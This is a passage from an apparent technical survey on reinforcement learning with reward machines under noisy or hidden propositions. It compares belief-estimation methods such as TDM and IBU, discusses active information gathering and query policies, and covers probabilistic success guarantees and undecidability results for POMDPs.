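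The car gets a reward of 1 for touching the target pillar and another 1 for then reaching the portal. It loses 0.2 each time it visits a wrong pillar, but touching the same wrong pillar again straight away brings no further penalty. The reward machine therefore has to record whether the car has reached the target pillar and which pillar it touched last. This takes six states, three for before the car reaches the target (no pillar yet, or either wrong one) and three for afterwards.

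For this task, Li and colleagues used a version of TDM that predicts the propositions first. One part of the network estimates which pillar the car is touching at each step. A recurrent part then takes these estimates and an encoding of the observations, and predicts the RM state. They found that this worked well with a limited dataset, because the network can also learn from the true value of each proposition. IBU multiplies the estimates together as if they were independent, whereas TDM's recurrent part can learn, for example, that fifty uncertain readings beside one pillar give little more evidence than one.

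For each of the three larger environments, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 episodes of random behaviour for training, 100 for choosing the training settings and 100 for testing. They trained the models for all three methods on equivalent data.

| Environment | Steps in the training data | Model used for TDM |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | none | handwritten rule: update only on the first dig in each cell |
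| Traffic Light | 103,000 | recurrent network, with further training on the policy's own data |
| Kitchen | 397,000 | recurrent network, with further training on the policy's own data |
| Colour Matching | 3.7 million | recurrent network that predicts propositions first |

Two other agents serve as upper and lower reference points. The Oracle receives the true labels. The memory-only agent receives neither labels nor an estimate of the RM state, so it has to learn from rewards alone what to remember. It uses recurrent PPO in the three larger environments. In Gold Mining, it uses Q-learning with the same six inputs that record which cells the robot has already mined.

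### Which agents learned the tasks

Li and colleagues trained each agent eight times in each environment. TDM learned about as fast as the Oracle and reached a similar final return in all four. The memory-only agent made little progress in any of them. Naive and IBU each worked in some environments and failed in others:

| | Gold Mining | Traffic Light | Kitchen | Colour Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
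| Naive | delivers pyrite | reverses through red lights | good policy | good policy |
| IBU | digs repeatedly in the same places | good policy | leaves the chores undone | good policy |
| TDM | good policy | good policy | good policy | good policy |

In each of the three larger environments, at least one simpler method also learned a good policy. Gold Mining was the only environment where TDM succeeded and both other methods failed, and there TDM relied on a rule that its designers wrote by hand. The experiments therefore don't show a case where only a learned history model can solve the task. They do show that TDM worked without anyone having to know beforehand which simplification would work in an environment. This is valuable because a designer could easily have guessed wrong. For example, rounding looks cruder than IBU but worked better in Kitchen.

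Matching the Oracle is also easier here than it sounds, because the information that its labels provide and no camera can is of little use in Traffic Light and Kitchen. In Kitchen, the Oracle knows from the foyer which chores are done. If all three are done, it can leave immediately and avoid the 0.05 penalty for opening the door, but this happens in only 1 of 27 episodes, so the average gain is about 0.002. In Traffic Light, the Oracle finds out that it ran a red light only after doing so, and any agent can avoid running one by facing the light and waiting for green. A harder test would be a task in which the agent can't remove its uncertainty so easily. TDM might then have a perfectly accurate belief and still get much less reward than the Oracle.

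### How accurate the beliefs were

Li and colleagues also tested the beliefs separately from the policies. They ran all three methods on the same 100 episodes of random behaviour and scored each step by log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the method gave to the true RM state. A score of 0 means certainty in the right state, and a probability of 0.5 scores about −0.69. They averaged the scores over all steps, and TDM was the most accurate in every environment.

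Even a perfect belief can score well below 0 if the history doesn't reveal the true state. Kitchen is a good example, because an agent in the foyer can't tell which of eight sets of chores is already done. The expected scores after ten steps there follow from the 1/3 probabilities:

| Belief after ten steps in the foyer | Expected log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Correct belief | −1.91 |
| Naive (no chores done) | −3.24 |
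| IBU (each chore done with probability 0.98) | −4.32 |

Naive beats IBU in this calculation because it is right in the 30% of episodes that start with no chores done. IBU assigns most of its probability to all three being done, which is true in less than 4% of episodes.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the test scores confident mistakes. Whenever Naive is wrong, it gives the true state a probability of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so Li and colleagues set the lowest possible score for any prediction at $\ln 0.01 \approx -4.6$. Naive's average score is therefore −4.6 times its error rate. If the lowest score were $\ln 0.001 \approx -6.9$ instead, Naive's average would be 50% worse at the same error rate.

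### Good policies from bad beliefs

In Colour Matching, all three methods learned an effective policy, but only TDM produced accurate beliefs on the random episodes. Li and colleagues say this is likely because a trained car drives right up to the target, where the detector's uncertainty is low. A car that moves at random may linger at the edge of the touching distance, and its episodes average roughly 1,850 steps. If the detector gave a 0.05 probability of touching on each of 50 steps at that edge, IBU would raise the belief that the car had touched the pillar to 0.92.

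Li and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it could be tested by measuring how accurate the beliefs are on the trained car's own episodes. If it is right, accuracy on random behaviour is a poor guide to how useful a belief will be. The belief needs to be accurate only in the situations that a good policy reaches, and a policy can learn to stay in situations where the belief is accurate. In Colour Matching, the car can do this by driving closer, which has almost no downside. In Traffic Light, it cannot do this while reversing, because no way of reversing brings the light into view.

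### Why recurrent PPO failed

In the three larger environments, the neural-network policies for Naive, IBU and TDM have the same kind of recurrent memory as the recurrent PPO agent, but they also have the estimated belief. Without it, recurrent PPO made little progress.

One likely reason is that TDM's predictor receives the true RM state as feedback at every step, so it can learn to register the package at the moment the car picks it up. Recurrent PPO has to learn from later rewards that the event was worth remembering. A training setting may have made this harder, because it traces errors back through only four steps when adjusting the network's memory. TDM's predictor has the same limit, but the limit affects it less because it is corrected at every step.

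The experiments don't separate the value of the belief from the value of the extra labels. A recurrent policy could also learn from the 2,000 labelled episodes, for instance by predicting the RM state as a side task while it learns to act. Li and colleagues didn't test such an agent. The extra labels can't be the whole explanation, though, since IBU had equivalent data in Kitchen and failed.

Parac and colleagues separately tested recurrent PPO with perfect sensors and with sensors at 90% and 80% confidence, giving it the label probabilities as well as the observations. At every noise level, it failed to solve three OfficeWorld tasks: delivering coffee, delivering coffee and mail, and visiting four places in order. Noise can't have been the main obstacle, because it failed even with perfect labels.

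Recurrent PPO did better in WaterWorld, where the agent is a ball that must touch other moving balls of particular colours. When the required order was red, green, blue, it learned much more slowly than the agents with a reward machine. When blue could come at any point, it was slow again but eventually solved the task. It made no progress when a fourth colour was added to the fixed sequence. Recurrent PPO can therefore learn some tasks of this kind, and task length seems to matter more than sensor quality.

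In these tests, the agents with a reward machine also had reward shaping, which gave them an advantage besides memory. But when Parac and colleagues removed shaping from their own method in the coffee task, it still reached a similar final return, though it learned more slowly. The lack of shaping therefore can't explain recurrent PPO's failure there. They did not include TDM in their comparison.

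### A general-purpose model as the detector

The 2024 test of GPT-4o in Traffic Light covers only Naive and IBU. It does not include TDM, which has to predict the state of a particular reward machine, a task a general model has not been trained to do.

Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the colour of the grid cell containing the red triangle that marks the car. They ran Naive and IBU on its answers for the 100 test episodes and scored the resulting beliefs by log-likelihood. GPT-4o nearly matched the custom classifiers and did much better than a network with random settings. They did not train a policy with GPT-4o, so the test shows that the beliefs were accurate on random behaviour, but not whether an agent could learn to drive with them.

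Naming the colour of a cell in a clean drawing is also an easy visual task. The robot-arm experiments in *RM-VLM* required harder judgements, such as whether a drawer was closed, and IBU did no better than Naive in them. A designer with a strong detector of propositions still has to combine its answers over time. The version of TDM used in Colour Matching suggests one way to do this, which is to keep a general model for the propositions and train only the part that combines them. The GPT-4o test did not include this approach.

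### What TDM costs

TDM's training data must include facts that the agent can't observe. Training the traffic-light predictor, for example, requires knowing whether the light was red while the car was reversing. A simulator provides this automatically, but on a real road it would take a second camera at the intersection, at least during training.

The experiments also used more labels than the 2,000 initial episodes contained, because the models for Traffic Light and Kitchen kept training on data collected by the policy. The learning curve for Traffic Light covers about 20 million steps. If the model trained on all of them, it used roughly 200 times as many labelled steps as the initial dataset contained.

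In Colour Matching, the predictor got no such further training, but Naive and IBU also did well there. None of the four environments therefore shows a learned predictor, kept fixed while the policy trains, leading to better behaviour than both simpler methods. This matters for anyone who plans to collect labels once and then train a policy without them, because an improving policy reaches situations that random behaviour rarely produced, and a fixed predictor may be wrong there.

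Li and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that TDM depends on a model for one specific reward machine, and some of the machine's transitions may be too rare in the data for the model to learn them. If random behaviour triggers a transition in one episode out of 1,000, a dataset of 2,000 episodes contains two examples on average and has a 14% chance of containing none. IBU is less affected because it takes the transitions from the reward machine and learns only to detect the propositions. An agent that moves at random might often pass a coffee machine and often pass the office, but seldom do both in the right order. That would be enough to train IBU's detector, but TDM's network would have to learn the rule about order from a handful of cases, even though the designer had already written it into the reward machine.

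If the task changes but the propositions don't, IBU can reuse its detector, but TDM needs a new predictor. Training it may not require new episodes, because if the designer has kept the true labels from the old ones, running the new reward machine on those labels gives the true RM states.

### The earlier version

The workshop paper tested a forerunner of TDM called Reward Machine State Modelling. Li and colleagues trained the predictor alongside the policy, using the policy's own episodes and the true RM states, over 25 million steps in Traffic Light and 10 million in Kitchen. Across eight runs, the agent did about as well as one that received the true RM state, and recurrent PPO did poorly.

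In one respect, this earlier test is stronger evidence for predicted beliefs than the 2024 tests. The car learned the task with policies that, unlike those of 2024, had no recurrent memory, so it could remember whether it had the package only through the belief.

The accuracy test was weaker. Li and colleagues measured how far each belief was from their handmade approximation of the correct one, over five random episodes per run, rather than scoring the probability of the true RM state. The predictor's beliefs were much closer to this approximation than those of the other two methods. The predictor had trained on the policy's behaviour and encountered random behaviour only in the test, so it coped with at least one change of behaviour. A predictor trained on random episodes would face the opposite change.

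## When should the agent act to find out whether a proposition holds?

The methods described so far interpret whatever the agent observes. An agent can also act to get information, as the trained car does when it turns to face the traffic light. This is worthwhile if the information could change a later decision and increase the agent's reward by more than looking reduces it.

### What a test is worth

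Suppose a mining robot holds ore that is gold with probability 0.6. Delivering gold earns a reward of 1, delivering pyrite earns 0, and the episode ends either way. The robot could instead go to a distant cell that certainly contains gold, for a return of 0.7 after accounting for the trip. Without further information, it should take the detour, because delivering the ore it holds has an expected return of only 0.6.

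A perfect test would let the robot deliver its ore if it is gold and take the detour only if it isn't:

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.88.$$

The gain of 0.18 is the value of information, which is the most that the robot should pay for the test.

An imperfect test is worth less. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, the test comes out positive 56% of the time, and the ore is then gold with probability $0.48/0.56 \approx 0.86$, so the robot should deliver it. After a negative result the probability is only 0.27, and the robot should take the detour. The expected reward is $0.48 + 0.44 \times 0.7 \approx 0.79$, a gain of about 0.09. Li and colleagues subtract 0.02 per move in Gold Mining, so at that rate the robot should go at most four moves out of its way for this test.

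| What the robot does first | Expected payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.700 | 0 |
| One imperfect test | 0.788 | 0.088 |
| Two imperfect tests with independent errors | 0.804 | 0.104 |
| Two imperfect tests, where the second repeats any error of the first | 0.788 | 0.088 |
| One perfect test | 0.880 | 0.180 |

Even with independent errors, a second test is useful only after a positive result. If the first result is negative, a positive second result would only bring the probability back to 0.6, and the robot would still take the detour. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 is also useless here, because even a positive result would raise the probability only to 0.69, just short of what is needed to change the decision.

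Repeating a reading can also do harm if the robot wrongly treats the readings' errors as independent. Two positive results would then raise its belief to 0.96 when the correct figure is still 0.86. If the detour left a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.7, the robot would deliver when it should take the detour, and would lose about 0.04 on average.

The test matters in this example because delivery ends the episode. In the coffee task, by contrast, an agent that is unsure whether it has coffee can try the office and lose only the time the walk takes.

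The robot also needs a belief that can change with the test result. An IBU belief does not respond to such a test, so a policy given only the current observation and that belief would lose access to the result once the robot moved on. TDM could learn to use the test if its training data included episodes with such tests.

### Planning with a map of uncertain labels

An optimal policy for the POMDP would include every test worth making, but computing one is rarely possible. In an office with ten cells and three propositions, there are $2^{30}$ possible maps of which propositions hold in which cells, about a billion. *Task-Oriented Active Perception and Planning in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Ghasemi, Bulgur and Topcu, 2020) proposes a method that needs less computation, for an agent that knows the layout and the effects of its actions but not which propositions hold where.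 The task is a temporal-logic instruction that the agent can complete in finite time, and a finite-state machine can track progress on it as a reward machine would.

The agent keeps a separate probability for each proposition in each cell and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reading. The sensor reports "true" with probability $\alpha$ if the proposition holds in the cell (its sensitivity) and with probability $\beta$ if it does not (1 minus its specificity). $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can depend on where the agent is standing and which cell it is looking at, so the agent can examine a cell from a distance, perhaps less reliably.

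Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, set out the rest of the loop:

1. The agent takes its readings and updates the map.
2. If the map has hardly changed, the agent continues with its current plan.
3. Otherwise, it rounds every probability at 0.5 and computes the plan that is most likely to succeed if the rounded map is correct.
4. It estimates the risk that the plan will fail because the map is wrong. To do this, it draws many complete maps at random from its beliefs and checks the plan against each one.
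5. If the risk is below a chosen limit, the agent takes a step. If not, it looks for a way to reduce its uncertainty first.

Step 2 uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The agent compares the old map and the new one with their average $m$,

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new} \,\|\, m),$$

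and adds up the results over all cells and propositions. Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. A single positive test of the ore, which moves its probability from 0.6 to 0.86, gives a divergence of about 0.04. Because the agent compares each map with the one from the step before, many small changes could add up to a large one without ever causing it to replan.

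Sampling complete maps avoids the double counting that undermines IBU. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress that an uncertain label differs from a random movement. A slippery move can have a different result each time the robot repeats it, whereas a fixed proposition stays true or false while the robot remains in a cell. Each sampled map fixes the labels of every cell, so a plan that digs in a cell with a 0.3 probability of gold finds gold there in about 30% of the sampled maps, however many times it digs.

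The ore example shows how this loop differs from a calculation of value. Rounding treats a 0.6 probability of gold as certainty, so immediate delivery and the detour both appear certain to succeed, and the method may choose either. If it chooses delivery, the sampled maps show a 40% risk of failure. With a limit of 10%, the agent would test the ore, test it again after a positive result because the risk was still 14%, and deliver after a second positive result. It would do this even if the penalty for the second test exceeded the 0.03 that the test is worth at that point, because the limit controls how often the agent fails without accounting for the penalty for testing.

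Ghasemi and colleagues tested the method on several finite tasks in which an agent moves in two dimensions. They report reliable performance that improved as the agent learned more about its environment. They also applied the method in a simulated city, using a drone that combined colour images with depth measurements.

### Learning the map and the task together

Ghasemi's agent needs to know how its actions work and what its task is. Verginis and colleagues remove both requirements with an agent that starts without a model of its movements, the reward machine or a correct map. It learns from true rewards and noisy readings over many episodes.

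The algorithm keeps two maps of label probabilities. One is a working map, which the agent uses throughout an episode, and the other is a running map, which changes with every reading. The agent also keeps a guess at the reward machine. Each episode goes as follows:

1. The agent rounds the working map at 0.5 and feeds the resulting labels to its current machine.
2. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated return, but takes a random one 30% of the time in the experiments. It then receives the true reward and updates its estimates for every RM state, as in QRM.
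3. At each step, it updates the running map by Bayes' rule.
4. After the episode, it checks whether its machine would have produced the same rewards. If not, it stores the trace, finds the smallest machine that fits all the stored traces, and restarts its value estimates.
5. If the running map now differs enough from the working map, it becomes the new working map. The agent then discards its machine, its value estimates and its stored traces.

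Small changes add up because the running map is compared with the working map, not with the map from one step earlier. The experiments also used a very low threshold of $10^{-5}$, so a change in a single probability from 0.500 to 0.505 is enough to exceed it.

The algorithm has to discard the traces because they contain labels from the old map. An agent that stored its positions instead of labels could relabel its old episodes and keep using them. The algorithm also leaves some evidence unused, since it updates the map from sensor readings alone. A reward earned on a path that supposedly runs through an obstacle suggests that the obstacle isn't there, but the algorithm uses the reward only to update its guess at the reward machine.

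How much a wrong label matters depends on the task. In the ten-cell office, a single false obstacle just above the office means that no reward machine fits the rewards, because a path through it can have the same labels as a path through a real obstacle. But if the task is to bring either coffee or water, mistaking water for coffee does no harm, so checking that label would be useless. The algorithm treats all label changes alike and never chooses an action in order to check a label.

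### When the learned map is right

Verginis and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, given unlimited training, under two conditions. The rounded map must match the true labels in every cell from some episode onwards, and each episode must last at least

$$2^{|S| + 1}(|U| + 1) - 1$$

steps, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $|U|$ the number of RM states. For the ten-cell office and a machine with four states, this is 10,239 steps. For the 108 cells of OfficeWorld, it is more than $10^{33}$. The experiments there used episodes of at most 2,000 steps, so the theorem doesn't explain their success.

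The condition on the map depends on the sensor. Each report of "true" multiplies the odds that the proposition holds by $\alpha/\beta$, and each report of "false" by $(1-\alpha)/(1-\beta)$. If the errors are independent and the agent knows $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the readings move the odds towards the truth on average whenever $\alpha \neq \beta$. Verginis and colleagues tested this with randomly chosen sensors but did not prove it, though it is a standard property of Bayesian updates.

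The size of the difference between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determines how many readings the agent needs. On average, the agent needs about three readings to go from even odds to 99% certainty when $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and nearly 60 when they are 0.6 and 0.4. A sensor that is always wrong is as useful as a perfect one if the agent knows this.

None of this helps with a persistent error such as the pyrite, which would make the agent certain of the wrong label. The update also treats the labels in different cells as independent, so discovering that one rock is pyrite doesn't affect the agent's belief about a similar rock nearby.

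### How well it worked

Verginis and colleagues first used floor plans from HouseExpo, a collection of indoor layouts. The agent had to go to a bedroom or an office and then to the kitchen. They trained it five times in each of 75 layouts, with four sensor models. The median run reached full reward after 40,100 to 48,900 steps, depending on the sensor. With a random map that never changed, this took 189,900 steps, even excluding the 12 layouts where searching for a machine took too long. In a harder task, the agent had to reach the kitchen without entering the bathroom, then the bathroom without entering the bedroom. Without updates to the map, it never found a machine for this task.

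The next experiments used two grid worlds, with ten runs for each sensor. In OfficeWorld, the agent had to get coffee, then mail, and take both to the office. In a crafting game, it had to collect materials and use tools in the right order to build stairs.

| Sensor | Average changes of working map, OfficeWorld | Median steps to full reward, OfficeWorld | Median steps to full reward, stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
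| Always right | 1 | 776,000 | 1,435,600 |
| Always wrong, and known to be | 1 | 776,000 | 1,242,800 |
| $\alpha$ and $\beta$ drawn from 0.1 to 0.9 | 2.8 | 818,300 | 1,531,200 |
| $\alpha$ and $\beta$ drawn from 0.4 to 0.6 | 5 | 737,600 | 1,825,600 |

With a poor sensor, the map changed more often, but learning was not consistently slower. Verginis and colleagues explain that the map settles after about 500 steps, while the policy takes hundreds of thousands. The sensor model probably helps too, because it gives a reading of every cell at every step, so the agent doesn't have to go anywhere to look. Under these conditions, acting to gather information could save very few steps.

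Two standard learning methods failed in both grid worlds. Because they had neither a reward machine nor a map that improved, this comparison doesn't show how much the map updates contributed. The floor plan experiments give better evidence because the methods compared there differed only in their map updates.

However, a robot with one attempt at a task in an unfamiliar building could not spend 500 steps wandering, and each detour to check a label would reduce its chance of finishing in time. Ghasemi's planner suits that case better, but it requires advance knowledge of the task and the effects of the robot's actions.

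### Learning when to query a detector

An agent can sometimes find out whether a proposition holds by running a detector or asking a person, and it can decide at each step whether to do so. In *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions*, Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2023) train an action policy that moves the agent and a query policy that determines whether it consults the detector.

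The agent tracks its progress by rewriting its instruction. If the instruction is "go to *a* and then *b*, or go to *c* and then *d*", reaching *a* leaves "go to *b*, or go to *c* and then *d*". Each remaining instruction works like an RM state. After a query, the agent uses IBU to update its belief over these instructions, based on the detector's probability for each event. If the detector gives *a* a probability of 0.8 and *c* 0.2, the agent assigns 0.8 to the instruction that would remain after *a* and 0.2 to the one that would remain after *c*. If the agent doesn't query, the detector returns "no event" with certainty and the belief doesn't change.

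As with IBU in general, repeated queries can corrupt the belief. Suppose exactly one of two events has happened in a square, and the detector gives each a probability of 0.5. After two queries, the belief assigns a probability of 0.5 to both having happened, which is impossible. A query policy can learn to avoid this by querying only once in the square. This is similar to the once-per-location rule in Gold Mining, but it doesn't require a list of visited places.

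Hatanaka and colleagues tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid. In some squares, either *a* or *b* is true in a given episode, and the agent has to rely on the detector to find out which. The detector is either an "expert", which is right 95% of the time and reports that confidence, or a "beginner", which gives each event a probability of 0.5. The agent isn't told which one it has. The reward is 1 for completing the task by a route that avoids the uncertain squares and 1.4 for completing it through them.

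The uncertain route is therefore worth about $0.95 \times 1.4 = 1.33$ with the expert but only 0.7 with the beginner. If the two detectors are equally common, an agent that queries before choosing can expect about 1.165, compared with 1.015 for always taking the uncertain route. The information is worth 0.15, but only 0.015 if 95% of the detectors are experts. This fits the results, in which an agent that tracked only the most likely event did as well as one with a belief when experts dominated, but significantly worse when the detectors were equally common.

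A query also uses up one of the episode's 200 steps. In a second experiment, each query in an empty square had a 10% chance of ending the task in failure, so an agent that queried in nine empty squares would fail in about 61% of episodes. Hatanaka and colleagues compared four agents under this rule, on tasks of the length used in training and on longer ones. They counted a choice as suitable if the agent relied on the expert and not on the beginner.

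| Agent | Average return | Suitable choices | Return on longer tasks | Suitable choices on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and separate query policy | 1.13 | 95.1% | 1.07 | 86.9% |
| Most likely event only | 0.99 | 49.1% | 0.96 | 48.3% |
| Belief, query at every step | 0.99 | 64.5% | 0.91 | 54.9% |
| Belief, query as one of the ordinary actions | 1.01 | 49.6% | 0.68 | 33.1% |

The full method came close to the 1.165 possible without the penalty. The agent that had to query at every step learned to go around the empty squares, entering fewer than one per episode on average, compared with about nine for the full method.

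These results show that an agent can learn when to ask, but the designers chose the penalty. The 10% failure rule represents the damage a false detection would do, and the detector was always right outside the uncertain squares. The training rewards also depended on the true events, as in Li and colleagues' work.

Hatanaka and colleagues repeated the test with a simulated robot arm that inspects pipes through a camera, where it was uncertain whether a meter reading was normal. Their method again made the most suitable choices. They also demonstrated a version in which querying means asking a human operator to move the camera and judge what it shows.

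### Who looks, and how

Hashimoto, Tsumagari and Ushio (2022) study a ground rover and a copter that plan and explore together under a temporal-logic task. If the copter scouts, the rover doesn't have to move just to gather information. According to Hatanaka and colleagues' comparison, their method keeps a belief over states and updates it when it detects an event. Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues, in *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, also plan for several robots. In their setting, the positions of the walls are known, but the identity and exact position of each landmark are uncertain.

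The agent may not know which actions would reveal whether a proposition holds. *Learning to Act for Perceiving in Partially Unknown Environments* proposes a method for learning which situations reveal a property, so that the agent can plan to reach them. In its example, a robot has to turn on the light and look at a cup from above to find out whether the cup is full of coffee.

Other planners don't need to find out whether a proposition holds. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a controller, designed by Kress-Gazit and co-authors in 2009, that works in every environment the designer considers possible. It needs no estimate of how likely each environment is, but it exists only if one strategy can succeed in all of them.

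More recent work still has the robot search but relaxes other assumptions. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) presents a planner that assumes nothing about the sensor's error rates, which Ghasemi's and Verginis's Bayesian updates both require. *Concurrent Semantic Search and Mission Execution for LTL Missions in Unknown Environments* (2026) lets the robot start its task before it has finished exploring.

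## Can success be guaranteed when the labels are uncertain?

For an agent with uncertain labels, a guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that the true trace of an episode satisfies the task:

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\text{true trace satisfies the task}) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

A bound on the estimated trace would be much weaker than one on the true trace, because a robot can record a successful delivery while carrying pyrite. The probability of success accounts for chance events in the environment, sensor noise and any randomness in the policy $\pi$. It can be calculated exactly if the agent learns each label as it occurs. If the labels stay hidden, planners with a model of the environment can still compute lower bounds. Without such a model, a designer can use the detector's error rate.

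### When the agent learns each label on arrival

*LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) considers a robot that knows where it is but can't predict what it will find in the next region. Each proposition has a known probability of being true in each region, independently on every visit, and the robot reads it correctly on arrival. A finite-state machine built from a temporal-logic instruction takes the place of an RM but has no rewards. The robot always knows the machine's state because only future labels are uncertain. The region, the latest label and the machine's state together form the state of an ordinary MDP.

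Suppose a robot needs a spare part and can look in either of two rooms at each step. It fails if it meets a forklift.

| Room | Part present | Forklift present | Visit succeeds | Visit fails | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.270 | 0.100 | 0.630 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.020 | 0.882 |

Let $x$ be the highest possible probability of eventual success. After a visit with neither outcome the robot is back where it started, so

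$$x = \max(0.27 + 0.63x,\;\; 0.098 + 0.882x).$$

Always choosing room A gives $0.27/0.37 \approx 0.73$, and always choosing room B gives $0.098/0.118 \approx 0.83$. The robot should therefore keep trying room B, although room A would be better if the robot had only one visit left. For larger problems, Ding and colleagues compute these values with a linear program, which finds the smallest values that are at least as large as what any available action would give.

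The 0.83 success probability depends on the rooms' contents being drawn independently at each visit. If the contents of both rooms stayed fixed for the whole episode, a robot that kept returning to room B would succeed with probability 0.098. Even the best plan, which tries B once and then A, would succeed with probability only $0.098 + 0.882 \times 0.27 \approx 0.34$. Ding and colleagues consider independence reasonable when the propositions change faster than the robot travels.

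In their case study, a robot repeatedly collects surveillance tasks and has to observe an event before collecting the next one. One event appears with probability 0.8 on each visit. The robot can return until it sees the event, so the best policy succeeds with probability 1. The MDP had 15 states and the machine had 52, giving 780 combinations, and a laptop solved the problem in about seven seconds. In 2011, Ding and colleagues described the partially observable version as an open problem.

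### Reaching a target when the labels are hidden

If the agent can't read the labels even on arrival, its problem is the POMDP over pairs $(s, u)$ that Li and colleagues define. A task on finite traces succeeds when the machine reaches its accepting state $u_A$. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering $u_A$ and 0 otherwise, without discounting, its expected return equals its probability of success. Any POMDP planner can try to reach the target set, which contains all pairs $(s, u_A)$.

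With a fixed deadline, a planner could find the best policy exactly by comparing all responses to all possible histories. But with five actions, ten observations and 20 steps, there are $50^{20}$ histories, or about $10^{34}$.

### What no algorithm can decide

Without a deadline, some planning problems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly in finite time. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, by Madani and co-authors, proves this for problems including whether a POMDP has a policy whose value exceeds a given threshold. The result applies when the agent has only probabilistic information about the state and the horizon is infinite or has no fixed limit. A coffee task without a step limit is in this class, even though every successful episode ends.

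Approximation doesn't avoid the problem. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) cites a result about agents that receive no useful observations and must commit to a finite sequence of actions. Even if we know that either some sequence succeeds with probability at least 0.99 or every sequence succeeds with probability at most 0.01, no algorithm can always determine which is true.

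Chatterjee and colleagues study ω-regular objectives, which are conditions on infinite traces that a finite-state machine can check, such as "keep returning to the depot forever". They prove that, for all of these objectives, it is decidable whether a policy with finite memory can succeed with probability 1. Deciding this can take exponential time, and the policy may need an exponential amount of memory.

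| Question | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|
| What is the best success probability within a fixed deadline? | yes, but usually far too slowly |
| Without a deadline, does any policy succeed with probability above 0.9? | no |
| Can a finite-memory policy succeed with probability 1? | yes, in exponential time |
| How often does one given finite-memory policy succeed? | yes, by solving linear equations |

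The third answer depends only on which outcomes are possible, so it stays correct even if the designer has slightly misjudged a sensor's error rate. But noisy detectors rarely allow certainty. In the modified Gold Mining game, pyrite can pass the chemical test any number of times in a row, so no number of positive results guarantees a successful delivery.

The undecidability results concern the best possible policy, but a guarantee requires only a policy that is good enough. If some policy succeeds with probability above 0.95, a planner that keeps extending its deadline will eventually find one. If no such policy exists, the planner may search forever without proving that.

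### Lower bounds from planners

Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use a planner called SARSOP, which concentrates on beliefs that the agent could reach by acting well. For a fixed plan of how to react to observations, let $\alpha(s, u)$ be its probability of success if the true pair is $(s, u)$. From belief $b$, the plan succeeds with probability

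$$\sum_{s, u} b(s, u)\,\alpha(s, u).$$

The planner stores many such plans and uses the best one for the current belief. The agent could carry out any of them, so the highest of these sums is a lower bound. A separate calculation gives an upper bound, and the planner runs until the gap between the bounds is small enough.

| Task | Environment states | Lower bound on success | Gap to upper bound | Time |
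|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit two places in a 10 × 10 grid and avoid a third | 101 | 0.904 | 0.0099 | 207 seconds |
| Fly a drone to a corner undetected, 5 × 5 grid | 626 | 0.94 | 0.008 | 78 seconds |
| Fly a drone to a corner undetected, 7 × 7 grid | 2,402 | 0.94 | 0.019 | 3.5 hours |
| Collect a good rock, no bad ones, and leave, 7 × 7 grid | 12,545 | 0.979 | 0.0009 | 87 seconds |

In the rock task, a rover can't see which rocks are good, and its long-range sensor becomes less accurate with distance. This task is close to Gold Mining with a chemical test, and the planner solved it easily. On the larger drone grid, the planner ran out of memory before the gap reached the intended 0.01, although this problem has about a fifth as many states as the rock task. Bouton and colleagues explain that the drone has to spread its belief over all the places where an unseen ground agent might be.

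They also simulated 10,000 episodes of the 10 × 10 task, and the success rate settled close to the lower bound.

Bouton and colleagues apply the same reduction to tasks that never end, but the probability of success they compute for these tasks can be too high. Their method first finds the states from which an agent that sees the hidden state would be certain to succeed, then counts reaching any of them as success. Suppose two hidden states look identical, and the agent must press left in one and right in the other. A wrong press ruins the task, and each correct press is followed by a new random state. An agent that sees the hidden state never fails, so the method counts reaching either one as success. An agent that has to guess has a probability of about 0.001 of pressing correctly ten times in a row. The tasks in the table all end, so this problem doesn't affect them.

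Another way to get a lower bound is to limit the policy to a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory states and switches between them after each observation. The environment, the reward machine and the controller then form a finite Markov chain, whose probability of success can be found by solving linear equations. In the coffee task, a controller with ten memory states would give $432 \times 10 = 4{,}320$ equations. According to Bouton and colleagues, Sharan and Burdick took this approach in 2014, and limiting the memory allows such methods to handle thousands of states. *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications* (2020), by Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick, lets the controller choose at random and improves it in rounds, so a user can stop at any time and keep the best controller found so far. A small controller may do much worse than the best policy,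 but its calculated success probability is exact if the model is right.

### Trading success against reward

A designer may want the agent to earn as much reward as possible while still completing the task with a required probability. Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, extend a method they first presented in *Optimal control of partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022). In each round, a POMDP planner maximises

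$$\text{reward} + \lambda\,\big(\Pr(\text{success}) - (1 - \delta)\big).$$

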